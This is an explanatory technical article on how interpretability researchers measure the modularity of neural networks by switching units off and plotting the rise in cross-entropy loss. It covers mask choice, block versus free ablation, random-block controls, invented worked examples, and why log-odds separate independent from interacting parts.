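# Measuring how modular a neural network's computation is with ablation-loss curves

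## What modularity means in a neural network, and why it is measured by switching parts off

An ablation-loss curve plots how much worse a neural network predicts as researchers switch off more of its parts. The horizontal axis shows the number or share of parts switched off, and the vertical axis shows the rise in cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of prediction error. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these curves to ask whether a network's computation is modular, meaning roughly that it divides into parts that can work without one another. If a language model handled computer code in a separate part, engineers could study or remove that part without first understanding the rest.

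### Neurons, heads and loss

A neural network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight set in training, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

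Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back. Attention heads carry information between tokens. For example, a head might copy a person's name from an earlier sentence to the position of a later pronoun. Layers of ordinary neurons, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every token that could come next.

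Cross-entropy loss scores those probabilities. For a single prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats. If the text is "She sealed the letter and put a stamp on the" and the next word is "envelope", a model that gave "envelope" a probability of 0.40 has a loss of −ln 0.40, or about 0.92 nats. If an experimenter switches off some neurons and the probability drops to 0.10, the loss rises to −ln 0.10, or about 2.30 nats. The increase is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, because the probability fell to a quarter of its original value. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats.

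Experimenters average the loss over many tokens. An average rise of 0.1 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens fell by about 10%. How serious a rise is depends on the starting loss. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, at least when measured by the training compute needed to reach each loss.

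Switching a part off is called ablation. The experimenter replaces the part's output with an uninformative or altered value and runs the network as usual. The replacement may be zero, the part's average output over the training data, or random noise. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose using the constant that raises the loss least. A unit is anything the experimenter switches off as one piece, and it can be a neuron, an attention head, a single weight or something more abstract.

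Sorting units into groups by what they respond to is difficult because many units are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes both neurons and attention heads as polysemantic and difficult to interpret. A leading explanation is superposition. A layer of 1,000 neurons can represent far more than 1,000 features if each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons (which researchers call a direction) and the patterns overlap a little. Each neuron then takes part in many features, so its activity has no simple description.

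### Three meanings of "modular"

People use the word "modular" for at least three properties of a network. A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It is functionally modular if different parts serve different tasks. The third property is separability. A part is separable if it still does its job when the rest of the network is switched off.

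*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tests whether the first two of these go together, using a small network with two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half receives an image of one handwritten digit, and the network must return one digit if the two have the same parity (both odd or both even) and the other if they don't. The halves therefore need to exchange only one bit, and each could in principle specialise in its own digit. The paper varies *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that are present, and measures structural modularity with a standard graph measure, *Q*, which for this network equals ½(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). *Q* ranges from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when no connections join the halves.

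They then measured specialisation in three ways: by retraining only the last step of each half to name a digit, by searching for the weights that matter most to each digit, and by correlating activity across inputs. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. At *Q* = 0.35, or roughly 18% of the cross-connections, they found little or none on any measure. The network is tiny and the task artificial, but the result shows that a network can have clearly modular wiring while both halves do much the same work, so wiring alone doesn't establish specialisation.

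Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found a similar gap in networks that they trained to form non-interacting clusters. The networks' circuits (the sets of parts that each carry out one particular behaviour) got smaller, but the clusters showed no more task specialisation than usual. The training procedure in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) puts no constraint on the weights. Instead, it activates a single group of neurons per routed layer for each input, which the paper calls usage-based rather than structural modularity.

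Separability is a different property. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied language models trained so that most of their weights were zero, and isolated a small circuit for each of several simple tasks. Ablating every neuron outside a circuit left the loss on its task intact, while deleting the few neurons inside it severely harmed performance on it. The first result shows separability. The second shows only that the task needs those neurons, which would also be true if they relied heavily on other parts of the network. A part can serve only one task and still be useless by itself, much as a system that locates objects in a scene may do better with information about what the objects are.

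All three meanings also depend on what counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that researchers have conflated the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the computation is not modular. Two independent computations can each occupy their own set of directions while every neuron contributes to both. Superposition does not settle whether the computation is modular, because it concerns how features share neurons, not whether one computation can fail while another survives.

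Part of Saha and her colleagues' evidence comes from small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. They looked for a double dissociation, the classic test in neurology, in which damage to one part harms task A but not task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. For a pair of unrelated tasks in networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00, while ablating directions learned for the purpose gave 0.47. For pretrained language models, they rely largely on whether similar sentences end up close together, which is weaker evidence about what the model uses.

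### Cutting the weight graph

Structural modularity is the easiest of the three to measure because the weights can be read directly. An early paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan et al., 2020), treated the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the strengths of the links, and used a method from graph theory to divide it into clusters. It found that networks that had been trained and then pruned (had their weak connections removed) were more modular than randomly initialised ones, and often more modular than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

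The score is the normalised cut. For each cluster, the strength of all links leaving it is divided by the total link strength of its neurons, and the score is the sum of these fractions. A low score means that little connects the clusters. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used 12 clusters, so the score could run from 0 to 12. Their untrained MLPs, on small images, scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Because uneven weights alone can create apparent clusters, they also shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, 50 or 100 times, and checked whether the real arrangement scored lower than the shuffled ones.

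Trained networks were often more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained were reliably more clusterable than 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. Results for mid-sized networks were less consistent. Those trained on the CIFAR-10 images mostly failed the shuffle test unless training combined pruning with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Filan and his colleagues had also guessed that clusters arise when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of images side by side. In one version both images showed the same class, and in the other the network had to add the classes of two unrelated images. The adding networks were more clusterable relative to their shuffles but not in absolute terms, so this evidence for the guess is suggestive at best.

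By 2021 the group had replaced the term "modularity" with "clusterability" for what it measured, and called it a graph-theoretic analogue of modularity. That seems appropriately cautious, because the calculation uses no data, activations or biases. A ReLU neuron with a large negative bias may always output zero, but its large weights still count in full. The graph also uses the absolute value of each weight, so two strong signals that cancel each other look like a strong connection.

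Superposition makes weights an even less reliable guide to modularity in language models. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes "interference weights", which are large effective weights that can join two components that never interact on real data. They arise because components share one residual stream with limited space. A weight graph would put the two components in the same cluster. Weights show which influences are possible, but modularity in the functional or separable sense depends on which ones the network uses.

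### Grouping units by what drives them or by what they affect

One remedy is to group neurons by how they behave when the network runs. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) distinguished two kinds of similarity they could be grouped by. Two neurons have upstream similarity if the same inputs drive them, and downstream similarity if changes in them have the same effect on the output. Lange and colleagues measured upstream similarity by how much two neurons vary together across inputs and how similarly they react to small changes in an input. They measured downstream similarity by how similarly two neurons affect the final layer and how much the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the other.

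Each measure had a normalised and an unnormalised version, making eight in all. Lange and his colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, discarded 21 that performed badly, and clustered the neurons of the remaining 249 by each measure. The upstream measures usually produced similar clusters, as did the downstream ones, but the clusters from the two families had little in common. The researchers concede that recognising handwritten digits may not require a modular solution, so the particular clusters should not be given much weight. Still, it appears that we can't tell which neurons have similar downstream effects by looking at which are active together.

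They also found that dropout sharply raised the modularity score, contrary to their prediction, and traced this to redundancy. Dropout pushes neurons to become near-copies of one another, presumably so that a copy can stand in for a missing neuron, and near-copies cluster well. They suggest this may also explain why dropout raised clusterability in Filan's networks. If so, the graph measure partly reflected duplication, which has little to do with a division of labour.

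Lange and colleagues call the definition of modularity an open problem, and there is no agreed measure of it. Some interpretability researchers argue that the existing scores, mostly borrowed from graph theory, measure the wrong thing. They think a score should measure how much information parts pass to each other, which ordinary statistics cannot reveal. Two parts that read the same input will share a lot of information even if neither passes any to the other. The only way to tell is to intervene, by forcing one part to take values it would not normally take on that input and seeing whether the other part responds. The researchers were unsure which values to force and had developed only part of a measure, but their argument for intervening does not depend on those details.

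### Why researchers switch parts off

Ablation is the crudest intervention of this kind, and neuroscience has long relied on a version of it. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a later version of their paper, Béna and Goodman describe lesions as possibly the most authoritative way to examine how the brain organises its functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used ablation to test clusters of neurons derived from the weight graph and from correlated activity. They switched off one cluster at a time and compared the damage with that from switching off each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Unusually important clusters were more common than expected by chance, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group.

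No single paper seems to have founded the practice of reading modularity off a curve of loss against ablation. What exists is a family of methods under various names:

- In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), the score of a group of weights is the change in loss when that group alone is off, and pruning proceeds from the lowest score upwards.
- The procedure in *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) removes as many connections as it can, smallest first, while holding the loss or accuracy at a chosen level.
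- *LLM Modularity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, plots a language model's performance on one task against its performance on another as pruning advances.
- OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes pruning a model down to the smallest circuit that can still perform a task.

Ablation measures what the network can do without the missing part, so removing a large weight that contributes nothing doesn't raise the loss. Ablation also fits an older definition by the engineer Hod Lipson, quoted by Lange and colleagues, which says that part of a system is less modular the more its contribution depends on elements outside it. Suppose that removing part A raises the loss by 0.2 nats when part B is running and by 0.9 nats when B is off. Then A's contribution depends heavily on B, and the two are poor candidates for separate modules.

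The other advantage of switching parts off is that nobody has to say what any unit means. The experimenter needs a way to choose what to switch off, some text, and the loss before and after. This is a considerable advantage because many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. Testing whether parts serve different tasks still requires someone to define the tasks.

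## How an ablation-loss curve is measured

Suppose a network has *n* units and an experimenter switches off a set *S* containing *k* of them. Write L(*S*) for the average cross-entropy loss over some dataset with those units off, and L(∅) for the intact network's average loss on the same data. The ablation-loss curve plots

Δ(*S*) = L(*S*) − L(∅)

against *k*, or against the share *k*/*n*. The definition doesn't settle which *k* units to choose, and most of the difficulty lies there. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 6 × 10¹³⁹ different sets of 100. Ideally the curve would show, for each *k*, the lowest loss that any set of that size gives. Nobody can compute this for a network of realistic size, so a published curve shows the best sets that some search method found, and the ideal curve lies on or below it.

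Experimenters also differ in whether they score the ablated network's predictions against the intact network's predictions or against the correct answers, and the two kinds of curve aren't comparable. Li and Janson, who call Δ the ablation loss gap, use the intact network's predictions. Their gap can't be negative, because no network can match those predictions better than the intact network itself. A gap measured against the correct answers can be negative, because some units do more harm than good on a particular dataset.

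### The procedure

1. Decide what counts as a unit, and collect data for each task of interest.
2. Rank the units by importance, or train a mask that selects them.
3. Switch off a growing share of the units, without retraining the network.
4. At each share, record the loss on each task separately, using data that played no part in the ranking.
5. Repeat with random sets of the same size.

What counts as a unit varies widely between papers, so "90% of units off" can describe different operations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* switches off neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) switch off single weights, but never biases, in small networks trained on five arithmetic rules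 at once. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, pruning a neuron removes its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights together.

The simplest way to rank units is to remove them one at a time and score each by how much the loss changes, as *On the creation of narrow AI* does. The paper uses the absolute change, so a unit also counts as important if removing it improves predictions. This takes a separate run over the data for every unit, which is too slow for large models. For a faster estimate, the paper uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It multiplies each of a unit's weights by that weight's gradient, adds the products and takes the absolute value, so one gradient calculation is enough to score every unit. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, these estimates correlate only moderately with the true scores.

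Scores for single units ignore interactions between units. ACDC, one of the search methods that Li and Janson compare, accounts for interactions by going through the connections one at a time and permanently removing each one whose removal raises the loss by less than a threshold. Each connection is therefore tested with the earlier removals already in place.

A learned mask is optimized over all the units together. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives each unit an adjustable number that turns it on or off, and uses gradient descent to tune these numbers to reduce both the task loss and the count of units kept. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

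The number of connections that appear necessary depends heavily on the search method. Li and Janson tested several methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". Their learned mask kept 385 connections at a loss gap of 0.220. The smallest set that ACDC found with a comparable gap had about twice as many. The network, task and replacement values were the same, so the search method accounted for about half of the apparent size of ACDC's set.

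The curve also depends on the order in which units are removed. Removing the least important units first shows how little of the network a task needs, while removing the most important first shows how quickly performance can fall. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) ranks a layer's units by the size of their activity and records a curve for each order. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation*, did the same but ranked units by how consistently they respond to images of one class. They tested the last convolutional layer of VGG16, an image classifier, on pictures of partridges. When they removed the most consistent units first, accuracy reached zero after about 38 of the layer's 512 units. In the opposite order, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 1.0 by the time 96% of the units were off,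 and then collapsed.

Every picture showed a partridge, so a network that answered "partridge" to everything would also have got that perfect score of 1.0. Only results on other classes can show whether the ablated network specialises in recognising partridges or gives the same answer to every picture, so the loss on each task needs to be recorded separately.

Zhao and Zhang's loss curve peaked at 12.32, higher than the 8.71 they measured with the entire layer switched off. The classifier was apparently confident and wrong when a few units were left on, whereas it gives every image the same answer when the whole layer is off. An ablation-loss curve can therefore peak before every unit is off.

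Retraining the network between the ablation and the measurement would make the curve measure what the remaining units can learn, rather than what they could already do. *On the creation of narrow AI* pruned Llama-3.2-1B either at random or by score, and after a moderate amount of further training the two versions performed about equally well. A curve measured at that stage would miss any difference in what the remaining units could do before retraining.

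Ablation loss needs to be measured on fresh data. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that four search methods had found on fourteen tasks, and the circuit with the better validation score often did not do better on held-out inputs. In one pool of circuits, it did worse in 24.4% of comparisons with one replacement value and in 46.2% with another.

### One mask for all inputs, or one for each

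A fixed mask switches off the same units for every input, while a per-input mask can switch off different ones each time. If ℓ(*x*, *S*) is the loss on input *x* with the set *S* off, and E stands for the average over inputs, then the lowest losses available at size *k* are:

- fixed mask: min over *S* of E[ℓ(*x*, *S*)]
- per-input mask: E[min over *S* of ℓ(*x*, *S*)]

The per-input loss can't be the higher of the two, because the search could always choose the fixed mask for every input.

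A modular network may use all of its units over a whole dataset but only a few on any one input. On mixed data, a fixed mask, which ablates the same units on every input, has to keep every unit that any input needs, so it doesn't reveal the modules. One solution is to fit a separate fixed mask for each task, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does for 20 small Python tasks, but someone then has to define the tasks.

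Choosing a separate mask for each input avoids this. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a size-limited set of connections for each prompt and averages the scores over a dataset. Parameter decomposition methods describe a network in terms of the parameters it uses on each datapoint.

Choosing a new mask each time can make the curve seriously misleading if the search uses the right answer. Suppose a network has learned nothing about a subject and picks one of four options at random under each mask. If its choices under different masks are independent, a search through only 20 masks has a 99.7% chance of finding one that gives the correct option. The resulting curve would be almost flat, but it would not be evidence of modularity. Choosing the mask from the network's activity alone removes this problem. If the search does use the answer, a sensible check is to repeat it with wrong answers as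 the target. If masks of the same size can produce those just as easily, the curve is flat because of the search.

### Free units and whole blocks

So far, the experimenter could choose any *k* units, which is called sparsified or unstructured ablation. In block-sparse ablation, the units are divided into groups, and the experimenter must keep or switch off each group as a whole.

The best choice of whole blocks can never beat the best choice of the same number of free units. To see why, divide 1,000 neurons into 50 blocks of 20 and keep five blocks. There are 2,118,760 ways to do this, and each of them keeps 100 neurons. Each is therefore also one of the 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to keep 100 neurons freely. The minimum over the larger collection can't be above the minimum over a part of it. If B(*k*) is the lowest loss with *k* units off in whole blocks, and U(*k*) the lowest with any *k* units off,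 then

B(*k*) − U(*k*) ≥ 0.

This difference is the loss added by grouping units into blocks. If it is near zero, choosing whole blocks works almost as well as choosing units freely. If it is large, units that are needed together lie in different blocks. This holds for both fixed and per-input masks, provided that both curves use the same kind of mask, the same data and the same replacement values. The difference also depends on block size. It is zero in any network when each block contains one unit, because choosing blocks is then the same as choosing units.

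The best free choice of units never raises the loss more than the best choice of whole blocks with the same number of units, but measured curves can break this rule because the searches are imperfect. Suppose a network has four units, and units 1 and 2 are copies of each other. Switching off either copy leaves the loss unchanged, switching off both raises it by 1.0 nat, and switching off unit 3 or unit 4 raises it by 0.1 nats. A free search that removes the two units with the lowest individual scores removes both copies and raises the loss by 1.0 nat. If the blocks are {1,3} and {2,4}, removing either block raises it by only 0.1 nats. A better free search would also have removed units 1 and 3. When the measured loss is lower for blocks than for free choice, the free search has therefore failed. Starting that search from the best block mask prevents this, as long as the search never accepts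 a worse set.

### An invented example with eight units

The following networks are invented. Each has eight units, and switching off several units raises the loss by the sum of the increases from switching off each one alone. Two tasks, A and B, are equally common in the data.

In network M, which is modular, ablating each of units 1 to 4 adds 0.5 nats to the loss on task A only, and ablating each of units 5 to 8 adds 0.5 nats to the loss on task B only. In network X, which is mixed, ablating each unit adds 0.25 nats to the loss on each task.

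With a fixed mask, the mean curves are identical. A unit in M costs 0.5 nats on half of the data, or 0.25 on average, and a unit in X costs 0.25 on all of it. Four units off cost 1.0 nat in either network, whichever four they are. A per-input mask separates the two, as the mean rise in loss (in nats) shows:

| Units off | M or X, fixed mask | M, per-input mask | X, per-input mask |
|---|---|---|---|
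| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With four units kept, M's loss does not increase, because the mask keeps units 1 to 4 for task A and units 5 to 8 for task B. X's loss increases by 1.0 nat.

The experimenter could also have found the difference between M and X with the fixed masks by recording the loss on each task separately. Switching off units 5 to 8 in M leaves the loss on task A unchanged and raises the loss on task B by 2.0. In X, it raises the loss on each task by 1.0. Averaging the increase over the two tasks gives 1.0 for both networks.

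The units can also be grouped into two blocks of four, with one block kept per input. With the blocks {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}, M's loss still does not increase. With the blocks {1,2,5,6} and {3,4,7,8}, each block holds half of what each task needs, so M's loss increases by 1.0 nat on every input, as X's does. M is as modular as before, so this increase comes from the choice of blocks.

A network can have a flat per-input curve without being modular, as a third network, S, shows. S handles 70 equally common kinds of input. Each kind needs a different set of four of the eight units, and removing any one of them adds 0.5 nats to the loss. There are 70 ways to choose four units from eight, so every combination occurs once, and S therefore has no modules in any useful sense. Its curves are still the same as M's. The fixed-mask curve matches because each unit matters for half of the kinds, and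 the per-input curve matches because every input needs only four units.

Blocks do distinguish M from S. Eight units can be split into two blocks of four in 35 ways. For M, one of these groupings adds no loss, 16 add 0.5 nats and 18 add 1.0, for an average of 0.74. The right blocks therefore add 0.74 nats less loss than random ones do on average. For S, all 35 groupings add the same 0.74 nats on average, so none does better than a random one.

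A flat curve shows sparsity (each input needs few units) or redundancy (the network has units to spare). It may also reflect training, since *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that image classifiers that generalise well withstand ablation much better than ones that have memorised their training data. That robustness seems a poor reason to call them modular. Evidence of modularity has to come from selectivity, meaning that ablating a block harms that block's own task more than others, or from a better curve than random blocks give.

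### Testing selectivity and beating chance

Selectivity has to be measured by how much removing units harms performance on different kinds of input, not just by which inputs the units respond to. The same 2018 paper describes little relationship between how selectively a neuron responds to a class and how much its removal harms classification.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian keep only the weights selected for one arithmetic rule and switch off the rest. They then divide the remaining accuracy on each rule by the full network's accuracy on that rule. The margin is this ratio for the rule the weights were selected for, minus the average ratio for the other four. In two of their training conditions, the margins were about 0.16 to 0.19. For comparison, even a perfect separation might not give a margin much above 0.5, because the researchers count accuracy bit by bit and guessing would get roughly half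 of the bits right.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more careful design. For each domain of tasks, it identifies the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, that contribute most to correct answers. It then compares the drop in accuracy on a domain's tasks when that domain's own neurons are ablated with two other drops. The first is the drop in other domains when the same neurons are ablated, which would be large if those neurons mattered to every task. The second is the drop in the original domain when other domains' neurons are ablated, which would be large if its tasks were fragile. The within-domain drop was the largest in every domain. To test whether this could be due to chance, the paper reassigned tasks to domains at random 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled labels gave as large a difference.

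For circuits, the usual control is a random set of equal size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit beats all 100. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random connections rarely form a working circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) shows how easy random circuits are to beat. In completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, a circuit with 0.4% of the model's nodes did better than 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained up to about 60% of the model.

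Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, make the test easier or harder by changing how they choose the random sets. They count how often a circuit beats random ones and use the binomial distribution to decide whether that rate exceeds a chosen threshold. As a control for single connections, they add a random path to a circuit and measure how much removing one of the new connections changes the result. If removing an original connection changes it no more than that, the original connection is probably unnecessary. They could remove 20% of the connections with little effect in two of the four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers.

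For questions about modularity, the right control is a random grouping of units into blocks rather than a random set of units. The random grouping should match the real one in the number of blocks, their sizes and their layers, so that only the membership differs. The experimenter should also choose the real blocks using one dataset and test them on another. Any finite sample has accidental patterns, so blocks chosen as the best of many candidates will beat random ones on the data used to choose them, even in a network like S.

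### Reducing a curve to a number

Papers often report the number of units kept at a set loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses a loss of 0.15 and takes the geometric mean of circuit size over its tasks. In nats, that loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct answer. Circuits were about 16 times smaller in a weight-sparse model than in an ordinary model of similar overall loss. This ratio held at any given loss, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact threshold.

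*The Local Interaction Basis* finds its crossing point by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains it and typically takes 10 to 20 steps. Bisection is reliable only if the loss rises steadily, and Zhao and Zhang's curve shows that the loss may not.

The number of components kept is informative only if the experimenter fixed the loss and let the size vary. Shi, Ouyang and Qian instead keep the top quarter of the weights in each layer by importance score, leaving out any whose score is practically zero. In networks trained without a penalty on large weights, the share kept was close to a quarter, which they acknowledge mainly reflects this rule. The much smaller shares in networks trained with a strong penalty are a real finding, because most weights in those networks had no measurable effect.

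Measuring the area under the curve avoids having to choose a threshold. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, plots faithfulness (how much of the full model's performance a circuit recovers) against circuit size. It reports the area under that curve, which rewards performance, and the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour. It approximates both areas from a few circuit sizes. In the eight-unit example, the average height of the per-input loss curve is 1.0 nats for X but 0.5 for both M and S, so the area doesn't distinguish M's modules from S's scattered sparsity.

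Faithfulness scores can also be unstable, because they usually divide by the gap between the full model and the fully ablated one. When that gap is small, minor changes cause large swings in the score. *Query Circuits* found the normalised score too unstable for judging circuits on single prompts and replaced it. Scores at a single circuit size can also mislead. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives results for GPT-2 circuits with 5% of the connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The circuit found on three-person sentences scored even lower on them, at −0.85. Neither circuit works at that size, so the first circuit's lower score on three-person sentences is little evidence that it fails to transfer. The paper also plots faithfulness across a range of sizes, which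 is a better basis for comparison.

Of the summaries of the curve, the gap to random blocks bears most directly on modularity. It is the average loss with random blocks minus the loss with the proposed blocks, at the same number of units off. In the example, it is 0.74 nats for M with the right blocks, −0.26 for M with the badly drawn ones, and zero for X and S with any blocks. Nats are more useful here than a percentile, which reaches 100 as soon as the proposed blocks beat every random grouping, even slightly. The gap is zero at both ends of the curve, where the units are all on or all off, so an experimenter who reports it at only one point should say how many units were off and why.

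## What the shape of a curve can show in theory

Even a perfectly measured ablation-loss curve can have more than one explanation. Suppose an experimenter has unlimited data and finds the best mask at every size, and the curve starts almost flat and then climbs steeply. This shape can arise when the parts depend on one another, because early removals do little harm while other parts can compensate, and later removals do more harm once none can. Parts that never interact can also produce it, because of the way cross-entropy loss converts evidence into nats.

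### A steepening curve from independent parts

An image classifier might distinguish two breeds of dog using five circuits, one each for the ears, muzzle, coat, tail and legs. No circuit uses another's output, and the last layer adds up their contributions to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right answer. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and log-odds of 2 mean a probability of about 88%. Adding is the right way to combine the circuits' clues if they are independent for a given breed. By Bayes' rule, each clue then multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on the other clues, and multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds.

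Suppose that each circuit adds 1 to the log-odds of the right answer. With *m* circuits running, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−*m*)).

The table compares this network with two others that start from the same log-odds of 5. In one, the circuits form a chain where each needs the output of the one before, and only the complete chain identifies the breed. In the other, the five circuits are copies, and any one of them is enough to identify the breed.

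| Circuits off | Independent: log-odds | Independent: loss | Chain: log-odds | Chain: loss | Copies: log-odds | Copies: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.007 | 5 | 0.007 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

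In the independent network, the first removal raises the loss by 0.011 nats and the last raises it by 0.380, about 33 times as much, although all five circuits contribute equally. This is because the loss rises, per unit of log-odds lost, at a rate equal to the probability on the wrong answer, which is 0.7% when all five circuits are running and 50% when none are. In the chain, whose parts depend on one another completely, the loss instead jumps at the first removal and then stays flat.

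The five independent circuits contribute equally, but an experimenter who tolerates a rise in loss of 0.05 nats could switch off two of them and might wrongly conclude that those two were redundant.

The same caution applies to pairs of parts. In an earlier example, removing part A raised the loss by 0.2 nats when part B was running and by 0.9 nats when B was off, which looked like strong dependence. But the loss can rise by the same amounts when the parts' contributions to the log-odds simply add. Suppose the intact network gives the right answer log-odds of 3, with A contributing 1.73, B contributing 2.21, and the rest of the network slightly favouring the wrong answer. The probability of the right answer is then 95% with both parts on, 78% without A, 69% without B and 28% without either. Removing A again raises the loss by 0.2 nats with B on and 0.9 nats with B off, even though A contributes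 the same amount to the log-odds in both cases. We therefore can't conclude from the loss figures alone that A and B are poor candidates for separate modules.

Plotting log-odds instead of loss would separate these cases. The independent network gives a straight line that falls by 1 at each step, and the other two each have a single sudden drop. When circuits differ in strength, the line bends even if the circuits are independent, because experimenters usually remove the weakest first. A better test is to remove A alone, B alone and both together. If the fall in log-odds from removing both equals the sum of the separate falls, their contributions add.

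When there are more than two possible answers, the quantity to plot is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. An experimenter could compare the logit of the correct next word with that of a specific wrong one. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains that this difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 1.2 makes one answer about 3.3 times as probable as the other.

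The experimenter should calculate log-odds for each input and then average them, because converting the average loss into log-odds brings back some of the bend. If half the inputs start with log-odds of 5 and half with log-odds of 1, removing one independent circuit lowers every input's log-odds by exactly 1, but the log-odds calculated from the average loss fall by only 0.90.

A straight line shows that the parts contribute independently to one answer, but they may all do the same task, as the five circuits in the example do.

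### What the network loses and what it fails to use

Removing a part can raise the loss for two reasons. The remaining units may lack information that the removed part had, or they may have that information in a form that the later layers can't use. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) derives an identity that separates the two.

They treat the units in a layer as sources *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ of information about a target *Y*, such as the correct label. The conditional entropy H(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average loss that any predictor could achieve using those units. An experimenter then replaces one source, *X*ⱼ, with a value that is independent of the target and of all the sources. Zero and the unit's average both qualify. The lowest achievable loss becomes

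H(*Y* | *X*₋ⱼ) = H(*Y* | *X*) + I(*X*ⱼ; *Y* | *X*₋ⱼ),

where *X*₋ⱼ means every source except *X*ⱼ. The last term is the conditional mutual information, or what the missing unit reveals about the target that the others don't. The proof is short. The replacement value reveals nothing, so a predictor that sees it is no better off than one that sees only the other units. The argument also holds for a whole block if the block counts as one source.

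No network can do better than this floor, and most do worse. The full rise in cross-entropy loss is

rise in loss = information lost + (mismatch after − mismatch before).

Mismatch is the extra loss a network has because its probabilities differ from the best ones its units would allow. If the intact network has almost no mismatch, ablation must raise the loss by at least as much as the information lost. If it has a lot of mismatch, ablation may reduce it, which is one way switching a unit off can improve predictions.

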